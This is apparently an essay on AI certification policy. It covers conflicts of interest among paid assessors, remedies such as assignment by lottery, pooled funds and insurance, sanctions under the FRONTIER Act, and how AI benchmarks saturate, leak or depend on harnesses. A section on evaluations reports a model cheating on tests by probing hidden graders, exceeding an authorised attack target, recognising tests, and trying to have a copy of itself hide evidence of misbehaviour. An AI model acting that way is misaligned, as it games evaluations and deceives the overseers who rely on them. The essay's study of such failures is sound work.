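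Each additional garage within 0.2 miles was associated with a pass rate roughly 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical controls. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, the effect was larger relative to the number that should have failed. The researchers estimate that one more rival meant an extra pass for about one in every hundred of those cars. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, which supports the explanation that the other garages feared losing customers. Competition increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones.

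The study was not an experiment, although the comparison with fleet garages rules out some other explanations. An IVO would have much more to lose from one unhappy client than a garage does, but regulators and journalists would also scrutinize it more closely. The finding about new garages is worrying for AI because every IVO would be new to the market when licensing began. A garage that also does repairs is in a similar position to a consultancy that could gain or lose other contracts with a developer it evaluates.

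#### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged thousands of loans into securities and paid agencies to rate the securities. Scholl says that if an analyst thought a security did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank went to a more compliant agency. This market is the closest parallel to frontier AI in its number of participants, since a few agencies depended on large clients that kept bringing new deals.

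Several studies agree with that account. Bennett and colleagues report that Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the bond market. Duflo and colleagues cite two others. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that issuers pay with one that investors pay, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged securities more accurately than its commercially minded ratings team.

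Besides being lenient, the agencies used models that underestimated how many borrowers could default at once. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake. Better incentives would not have corrected it, just as they would not help IVOs detect a weakness that none of their tests can find.

Duflo and colleagues think reputation may work better in a concentrated market, where each auditor has more to lose, but say recent American history shows that it is not enough without regulatory oversight. Reputation would also work slowly in AI. Investors eventually saw which loans went bad, but an IVO could pass inadequate safeguards for a decade before an accident exposed them, if one ever did.

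### Ways to weaken the client's influence

#### Fees that do not depend on the result

The simplest remedy is to forbid developers from paying more for a favourable finding. The FRONTIER Act would do this for compliance audits. It does not expressly ban such payments to IVOs, though the regulations on conflicts of interest could. In 2008, New York's attorney general made a similar change for credit ratings through an agreement that agencies would be paid upfront.

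A ban on fees that depend on the outcome is worthwhile because it removes the crudest incentive for leniency and has almost no drawbacks. But the next contract may be worth more to the certifier than any bonus on the current one, so a developer that is free to hire someone else next year can get round the ban. New York's vehicle-inspection garages, for example, charged the same for a pass as for a failure and were still lenient.

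#### Assignment by lottery or by a public body

A developer cannot shop for a lenient assessor if somebody else makes the choice. A regulator could choose the assessor at random or pick the one best suited to the risk, such as a biosecurity specialist for a model with unusually strong capabilities in biology.

Scholl objects that random assignment would eliminate the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their tests. That is true of a lottery that gives good and bad assessors the same chance. But a regulator could repeat some assessments, as in Gujarat, and give more work to the IVOs that did best. They would then compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the developer. The regulator might still choose badly, or favour an IVO that is lenient with a politically important company. It could reduce these risks by publishing its criteria in advance and drawing lots among the IVOs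 that meet them.

Assigned auditors also need adequate pay. Duflo and colleagues note that an assigned auditor will still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, and that without checks, an auditor may keep a higher fee without doing better work.

#### A pooled fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the time came to about $10 million to $50 million per company. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to what large American companies spend on financial audits. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, an American think tank, wants governments to contribute too.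 Anthropic has endorsed paying assessors from a pooled fund.

An assessor paid from a pool would not lose income for criticising one developer, but it would still depend on the industry as a whole. If all the contributors disliked strict assessments, they could threaten to stop paying, or use their seats on the board to appoint more lenient assessors. This is a real concern because the proposal suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial funding.

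A compulsory levy and a board that developers cannot outvote would solve most of this problem. The FRONTIER Act already includes a limited levy, as the under secretary would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them. Congress would have to expand that power considerably to pay for assessments. It might also give the money to the agency that assigns the assessors, because developers could still choose their assessors if a pool only paid them.

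#### Rotation

Mandatory rotation ends a certifier's work for a client after a fixed period. In the final year, the certifier has less reason to please a client it will lose anyway, and the next certifier may notice what it missed. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors who work with a single AI company.

But rotation has worked poorly where clients choose the replacement. Gujarat's old system barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three consecutive years, yet nearly a third of its readings still falsely showed plants passing. If the developer picks the next certifier, each rotation gives it another chance to find a lenient one.

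Rotation is also harder in a technical field, because a new IVO might need months to learn how a developer trains, monitors and protects its models, and there may be no qualified successor. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms when auditors need time to learn about a client. For frontier AI, a public body could assign an IVO to each developer for three or four years and then replace it. Changing only the lead assessor would be less disruptive and would help prevent excessive familiarity, but the IVO would still fear losing the contract.

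#### Insurers who bear the loss

AI Frontiers proposes replacing developer-chosen certifiers with mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the resulting damage, so it has a reason to inspect developers carefully and charge the unsafe ones more. A developer could shop for a cheap policy, but the insurer selling it would risk its own money.

The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire safety in its discussion of insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so its owner invests too little. An insurer that covers most of the street gains from nearly all of the protection and has more reason to pay for it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses achieving a similar effect without a commercial insurer by making developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. They might then form a mutual, an insurer that its members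 own, as many large American law firms have. Each member would want the others to be careful, but might be reluctant to let competitors look closely at its models.

One objection is that insurers may not want the business. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that insurers including AIG and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another objection is that insurers may not know enough. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether those customers have the controls they claim. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such controls.

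The lack of information is easier to fix for frontier developers than for the thousands of businesses that use their models. An insurer with one developer as a client could require access to the developer's records as a condition of cover and choose the assessor itself. Assessors such as METR would do much the same work, but the insurer that hired them would lose money if they were too lenient.

Catastrophes that exceed an insurer's capital are a harder problem. Suppose an insurer with $2 billion in capital covers a developer that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected loss to society is $50 million a year, but the insurer can lose no more than its capital, so its own expected loss is at most $2 million a year. On purely financial grounds, it would spend no more than that each year to prevent the disaster.

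Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover losses too large for any private insurer to pay. Developers above a threshold of computing power would pay the government a fee for every training run, priced according to risk. The government would have to estimate that risk, and Trout recommends basing the fee on effective computing power, a rough measure that does not account for how careful a developer is. Until officials can base the fee on how safely a developer operates, it would give developers more reason to train smaller models than to improve their safeguards.

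#### Government assessors

Government assessors don't depend on developers' fees, but that independence does not guarantee good inspections. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because it thought the state's own inspections were failing. Governments would also have difficulty finding enough experts.

A public body could avoid hiring for every assessment by repeating only some of them. Gujarat's repeat checks covered a fifth of the readings. If five very large developers each received two IVO reports a year, repeating a fifth of them would add two assessments a year. A body like CAISI could manage that, but its checks would be useful only if it had the same access to developers as the private assessors.

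### Fathom's case for competing IVOs

Fathom wants the government to set the goal and competing IVOs to work out how to test for it. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for keeping the builder, the tester and the standard-setter apart. In principle, IVOs would then compete on how well they test, because none of them could lower the standard. They would also use their own tools to examine the models directly, which Fathom compares to crash-testing a car. This could reveal dangers that the developer's own records do not show.

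The alternatives to competition have drawbacks that its critics can overlook. A monopoly assessor, whether public or private, would have little reason to replace an outdated test. Its blind spots would affect every developer, and nobody else would have the experience to point them out. Several IVOs with different methods could notice different dangers, and the under secretary could learn from their disagreements. Competition could also attract people who would never join a government agency. An organisation whose only business is verification would lose a good deal if it lost its licence, perhaps more than a large accounting firm loses by paying a fine.

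The case depends on a clear standard. If the government set a precise limit, such as a maximum probability of a certain kind of accident, IVOs would have less room to interpret it generously. The FRONTIER Act uses a looser comparison of benefits and risks, so one IVO could pass a developer by assuming large benefits where another would refuse it. A developer could ask IVOs about those assumptions before choosing one.

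Fathom admits that competition suits voluntary schemes better than compulsory ones. A developer that volunteers for verification usually wants to impress customers, insurers or courts, who can ignore an IVO known for leniency, whereas one legally required to hire an IVO mainly needs a finding that satisfies the law. Fathom nonetheless wants verification to be compulsory where the possible harm is catastrophic, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several.

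AI Frontiers describes a voluntary pilot in Connecticut, where the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). The pilot could give early evidence of whether developers prefer rigorous or lenient IVOs when they can choose, but it would not establish how they would behave under a compulsory federal scheme.

### Sanctions in the FRONTIER Act

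#### Losing the licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would have to write rules for revoking IVO licences. The bill lists several grounds, including a misleading assessment plan, lost independence and obsolete methods. Most importantly, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. It could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure came from the developer's refusal to act and not from the IVO's own work.

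That defence encourages an IVO to report any weakness it suspects, even if the developer objects. It might also encourage the IVO to report everything, which could hide one serious warning among 200 minor ones. The bill reduces this danger because, however many concerns the IVO lists, it must judge whether the planned actions are adequate after the developer has responded.

How well the threat of revocation deters leniency depends on the chance of detection. Suppose, with invented figures, that an IVO makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and thinks a critical report would create a 30% chance of losing that client. Its expected loss from honesty is $600,000 for that year. If its licence is worth $20 million in future profits and leniency carries a 1% chance of revocation, its expected loss from leniency is $200,000, so leniency is the better financial choice. If the government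 repeated a random fifth of assessments and caught half of the lenient ones it repeated, the chance of revocation would rise to 10% and the expected loss from leniency to $2 million.

The bill would allow such checks, since the under secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. It would not require them to be random or frequent, but the under secretary could add both requirements by regulation, which would bring the scheme closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

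The government would also have to be willing to use its power. In 2010, New York revoked the licences of 66 emissions-testing garages and suspended 109 others. It could do so because thousands remained. If only three IVOs held licences, revoking one could leave a third of the market without an assessor. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Scholl also notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of just $745,000. The FRONTIER Act would forbid IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything material, but its section on IVOs sets fines only for developers. A scale of fines, or a ban on taking new clients, would give the under secretary a lesser penalty to use when revocation seemed too drastic.

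#### Immunity from lawsuits

Victims of a catastrophe would rarely be able to sue the IVO that had approved the developer. The bill would make IVOs immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model they had assessed, provided they held a licence at the time. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. If a negligent assessment contributed to $5 billion in property damage but injured nobody, the owners would get nothing from the IVO. Victims who could sue would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand documents from the IVO until a court had considered a motion to dismiss. An IVO that had followed its obligations and the official guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

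For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited its premises but did not discover the fraud, which French inspectors exposed in 2010. PIP collapsed, leaving patients with little hope of compensation from the company, and some sued TÜV Rheinland.

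In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that national law governed when a certifier that failed in its duties owed patients compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

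PIP's certifier, like an IVO, assessed a company that could hide evidence from it, but the case is a less reliable guide to how courts should judge an assessment of a frontier developer. Everyone knew that industrial silicone was forbidden in the implants, but experts may reasonably disagree about whether a safeguard against a new kind of cyberattack is adequate.

Supporters of immunity can argue that without it there might be no IVOs. The bill defines catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion, and a single successful claim of that size would bankrupt almost any specialised assessor. Nonprofits might decide not to become IVOs, insurers might refuse to cover the rest, and those that remained might write reports mainly to protect themselves in court. After a disaster, judges would also have to decide how much testing a careful IVO would have done when no agreed standard existed.

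These are good reasons to limit liability, but they don't require near-complete immunity. Congress could cap damages at a multiple of the IVO's fees and require it to carry insurance up to the cap. It could also adopt a version of the European court's distinction, under which an IVO would not be liable for missing a well-hidden problem but could be liable for ignoring clear evidence of one. An IVO that read internal messages about a failing safeguard and asked no further questions would then risk having to pay damages as well as losing its licence.

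The bill's immunity covers only licensed IVOs, not compliance auditors. Auditors need it less, because checking compliance leaves less room for honest mistakes than judging adequacy.

#### Yearly reports on the market

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would also use its yearly reports on the market for IVOs to identify barriers to entry and recommend ways to protect IVOs' independence. The reports could reveal an IVO's unhealthy dependence on one developer before it caused much harm.

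The first report would be due a year after the bill became law. That is probably too early to learn anything about leniency, since developers would have a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire an IVO. The bill doesn't require the GAO to measure leniency directly, but the GAO could do so in later reports by comparing IVOs' findings with those of repeat assessments, and by counting how often developers changed IVOs after a critical report. With so few developers, even two or three such changes would deserve an explanation.

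## Why technical benchmarks do not stay fixed

A regulator can expose a lenient IVO by repeating its assessment, but only if competent assessors get similar results from the same test. Certifiers of ordinary products can usually count on that. A test for lead in a toy's paint is valid because it measures the substance that harms children, and repeatable because a second laboratory will get nearly the same figure. Doctors can defend the legal limit, and the method will still work when the certificate expires.

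Researchers built most AI benchmarks to compare models and track progress. A benchmark can serve for comparison if it ranks models correctly, but a certifier with a pass mark needs accurate scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, believes they are fundamentally broken but can be repaired. The best-documented failures come from tests of mathematics, programming and puzzles. Tests of dangerous abilities use similar methods, so they can fail in the same ways.

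### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for assessors to tell them apart. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

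Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. Digital Applied (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at roughly 88% in June 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch then kept private. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* gives the same percentage. A certifier that had chosen Tier 4 for yearly audits in July 2025 would have found the test nearly saturated by the second audit.

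Some of that rise came from corrections to the test. In an early check of a random sample, Epoch AI had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. By June 2026 it had found many more, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. Scores rose for all models, while their ranking stayed much the same. Such a change hardly matters for a league table, but it would matter for a certificate that depends on a fixed limit. If the limit were 50%, a model that solved 45% of the old problems and 60% of the corrected ones would have crossed it without changing.

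Tier 4 is unusual only in how closely people watched it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and found nearly half saturated, with higher rates among older ones. If a model could do every task in a test of help with biological weapons, a certifier could not tell from the test how far the model's abilities went beyond those tasks, or whether the next model needed stronger safeguards.

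### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. The model receives a description of a fault in an open-source program and the code from before the fix. It must write a repair without seeing the tests used to grade it, and it succeeds only if the repaired program passes all of them. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, after three experts had reviewed each one.

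In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention, so a correct repair that used another name failed. OpenAI had picked the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the rate for the whole set is presumably lower. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 82 of the 500 were defective. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and a model with no prior knowledge of the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%.

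Some models had already encountered the tasks in training, a problem researchers call contamination. The tasks came from public code, which developers use to train models, and every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some descriptions or repairs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them it recalled when the program's developers had added a feature that the description left out. Contamination makes a model look stronger than it is. There is no reason to expect this to offset the effect of faulty tests, which make models look weaker, because contamination varies from model to model.

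OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, the broken tasks it passes must make up at least a tenth of the total. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

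The number of broken tasks is a matter of judgement. OpenAI counted 200 in a review with AI agents, while the engineers it hired counted 249. OpenAI also has a stake in the count, because tests that reject correct work lower its models' scores, and it uses such benchmarks when it decides whether a model is safe to release. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would gain from removing the tasks its model had solved. A certifier should therefore have somebody other than the client decide which tasks to remove, preferably before anyone knows the model's results.

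### The setup around the model

A harness is the software that assembles a model's instructions, gives it tools and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides the clearest evidence of how much the harness matters. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. Players score higher if they need few actions by human standards.

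ARC Prize published two main scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the model's release in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. Testing with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness.

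A second setting, the amount of reasoning the model does before it acts, made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. Scores with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Oddly, Astra did twice as well with reasoning switched off as at the lowest effort. With the adapter, it never scored below 96.7%.

Two OpenAI staff reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once it could keep its earlier reasoning and a summary of its earlier moves. The staff concluded that a test measures the settings and instructions along with the model. Journalists can easily overlook this. TNW later acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's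 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%.

ARC Prize now reports both results because it considers both questions legitimate. The Standard harness compares all developers on equal terms, and the adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The adapter is better suited to testing for dangerous abilities, since neither customers nor anyone who steals the model will restrict themselves to a neutral harness. But it also makes the assessor rely on the developer's software, including a record of reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. The developer also has an incentive to score low on such a test, so it may offer the certifier the setup with the lowest score, whereas at a product launch it wants the one with the highest.

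### A certificate with a threshold

Suppose a scheme certifies a model as unable to carry out cyberattacks on its own if it solves fewer than 70 of 100 attack tasks. Suppose also that the harness matters as much as it did for Astra, so the model solves 63 tasks with a neutral harness and all 100 with its developer's.

If the scheme does not name a harness, two certifiers can follow the rules and still disagree on whether to grant the certificate. If it names the neutral harness, the model passes, but the certificate becomes misleading as soon as a customer runs the model with the developer's software. Naming the developer's harness gives the more cautious result here. But if a different model passed with that harness, the result would hold only until somebody built a better one.

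Chance also affects the result, because the 100 tasks are a sample of all the attack tasks that the scheme could have included. A model that would solve 72% of all such tasks should fail, but it would solve fewer than 70 in about 29% of samples. To be 95% confident that a model's true rate is below 70%, the certifier could accept at most 61 solved tasks, so the model with 63 would fail even with the neutral harness. A test of 1,000 tasks would reduce the effect of chance, and the certifier could then accept about 675 solved tasks, but it would not remove the harness's effect on the score.

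A careful scheme might require the model to stay below the limit in every setup that the assessors can devise in, say, four weeks. This rule is better, but its strictness would depend on how well the assessors can bring out a model's full capabilities.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR reports its results on a scale with no maximum. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time the people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the figure does not measure how long the model can keep running.

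In June 2026, METR (2026) calculated three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of attempts, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted the source code that gave the expected answer.

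| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Predicted success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | At least 87% |

The last column is only an illustration. It assumes a simple curve in which a model with horizon *h* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability 1/(1 + *t*/*h*). On that assumption, whether the model would usually fail or usually succeed at a project that takes a person a full working week depends on the scoring rule.

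METR normally counts cheating as failure because a model that steals the answer has not done the task. Counting it as success makes sense for some dangers, since an attacker does not care whether a model gets into a computer system by the intended route. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids the choice but leaves no data at all for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

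Even an undisputed horizon might be a poor guide to what a model can do in practical work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with data released by OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in that work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. One likely reason is that benchmark designers choose tasks with a clear right answer so that a computer can mark them, whereas real projects are messier. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. If he is right, a high horizon overstates what a model can do for its users, and perhaps for criminals.

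### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark score is useful to a certifier only if the model behaves in much the same way when nobody is testing it, and that is becoming harder to assume. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment and showing substantial awareness of its situation. A model that recognises a test might make itself look safer than it is, either by behaving better than it does in ordinary use or by deliberately doing badly at a task that would reveal a dangerous ability.

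After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This may well be a real improvement, but the same result would be expected if Astra had learned to recognise such tests, and the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

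METR was reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to spot, because this suggested that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. This worry has some basis, because OpenAI reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

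Unlike a laboratory measuring lead, a certifier therefore needs to know how a developer achieved a low rate of misbehaviour before it can interpret the result. For example, it needs to know whether the developer penalised the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, which could teach the model to conceal its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with not doing this, and says that an ordinary test before release cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. Establishing that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

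### From a score to an acceptable risk

Even if a test had none of these defects and showed that a model can guide a trained biologist through every step of making a pathogen, the certifier would still have to work out how much risk this creates. A rough estimate multiplies the number of groups that try each year, the chance that a group gets past the developer's safeguards, and the amount by which the model's help raises that group's chance of success. With invented figures of 20 groups, 5% and one percentage point, the model adds 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one a century. If groups got past the safeguards 50% of the time instead of 5%, the same model, with the same test score, would add one every ten years.

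The benchmark helps with only the last of the three figures, and only indirectly, because advice that looks right on a test may not work in a laboratory. Intelligence services know more than any AI assessor about how many groups might try. The strength of the safeguards needs separate tests.

Someone then has to decide whether one extra catastrophe a century is acceptable. None of the American laws and bills sets a maximum probability. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the June 2026 version of SB 813 called for standards on whether a system had achieved "a level of risk that is appropriate" to its purpose, its likely uses and the possible harm. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs weigh risks against benefits. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that officials block models that do not meet "high standards of safety",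 which also leaves the acceptable level of risk undefined. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor Newsom's experts were to advise in November on whether California should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

Limits on lead are based on long experience of how it harms children. No comparable record links benchmark scores to AI catastrophes, and compiling one would require catastrophes to happen. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the appropriate standards were not obvious, and that the way to learn was to build a trial testing regime and gather evidence. Trials can improve estimates of risk, but they cannot resolve disagreement about how much risk is tolerable. People who expect to gain from a model may reasonably accept more risk than people who would only bear the consequences.

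Developers set their own thresholds, such as the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but a certifier that applied them would be checking whether the developer complied with its own thresholds without assessing whether those thresholds were adequate.

### What keeps a test useful

Secret tasks protect against memorised answers. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, owns the 300 questions it ordered and has access to all but a holdout set of 50. When GPT-5.4 Pro was tested on Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch had withheld the other 20. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but one would expect the opposite pattern if OpenAI had trained the model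 on the answers. A certifier should also insist on withholding some problems from its client, particularly if the client paid for the test.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks curated by experts were less prone to saturation, the point at which a test becomes too easy, but that keeping the test data private made no difference. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. This avoids some of the faults of automatic marking but costs much more.

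Repeated runs help show how much of a result is luck. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that they were not all the same problems. Across both runs, the model solved eight different problems. If the tasks had been steps towards a weapon, the certifier would have wanted to know about all eight.

Version numbers show readers which version of a test was used. In January 2026 Epoch AI found two faulty problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch re-marked the stored answers to one of them. For the other, where the question was wrong, it re-ran every model that had scored above 10%. A certifier could correct its certificates the same way if it kept the model's answers and could still run the version it had tested. Its contract would have to guarantee access to that version, because developers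 withdraw old models.

When a test is no longer useful, its makers can replace it with a harder one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems that no mathematician had solved, so no model could have learned the answers in training. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Each attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none.

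With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, for a total of over $220,000. Epoch reports these results separately and has left the official score at 3%. The higher result may matter more for a certificate, since a well-funded attacker would not stop at $300. Epoch also expects solutions to end up in training data eventually, and plans to compare later models only on problems that were still unsolved at those models' training cutoffs.

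Assessors can also reach a sound conclusion from an imprecise measurement if the model is far from the danger level. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. It still judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, because even the top of that range was modest and nothing about the model's design or training suggested a new danger.

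GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to judge because the range of possible horizons was much wider. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Another expert could weigh that evidence differently. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

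## What a certificate can attest while the tests change

A certificate does not have to be based on a test score. If a developer has promised to test its models for biological risk and to strengthen its safeguards when a model scores above a limit, a certifier could make any of four statements.

| Basis | What the certifier could state | What remains open | What makes the statement out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
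| Fixed performance standard | This version of the model scored below the limit on this version of the test | What the model can do in another setup, and whether the limit is low enough | A new model, a better harness or a defect in the test |
| Management-system standard | The company has people, procedures and records for managing AI risk | Whether the procedures lead to safe decisions | A reorganisation, or procedures that staff no longer follow |
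| Compliance with the developer's framework | The company ran the tests it had promised and strengthened its safeguards when it had to | Whether it promised enough | A change to the framework, or a new model |
| Adequacy of the framework | The framework and safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Whether the certifier's estimates and value judgements are right | New abilities, new methods of attack or new evidence about the harm |

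Adequacy comes closest to what the public wants to know, but it depends most on judgement and can go out of date fastest.

A performance standard lasts longer if it specifies an amount of testing effort rather than particular tasks, which quickly go out of date. For example, a scheme could require that five specialists, using any method known at the time, fail to get complete weapon instructions past the safeguards in 400 hours. The specialists would bring new methods each year without anyone rewriting the standard, although the result would depend on how good they were.

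### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Several frontier AI developers already hold management-system certificates. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The standard, published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The company chooses its own safeguards, because the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls" but offers a checklist of them, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*.

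Anthropic (2025) announced in January of that year that it had received its certificate from Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic called the certificate independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for dealing with risk, and named "rigorous testing and monitoring" as one element. A management-system audit establishes only that the company has a process for testing and follows it, though a reader could take Anthropic's wording to mean that Schellman had found its tests of dangerous abilities rigorous. The public register entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), lists the company and the standard but no scope and no finding about any model.

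The other developers describe their scopes in more detail. *Security & privacy* gives the scope as OpenAI's consumer and business AI products and models, and displays a certification badge without naming the certifier. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which products fall under which security and privacy standards, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. A hospital considering ChatGPT for Healthcare can therefore look up whether OpenAI's information-security certificate covers it, but not whether the AI certificate does. Microsoft has a certificate from the certifier Mastermind for two products, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.

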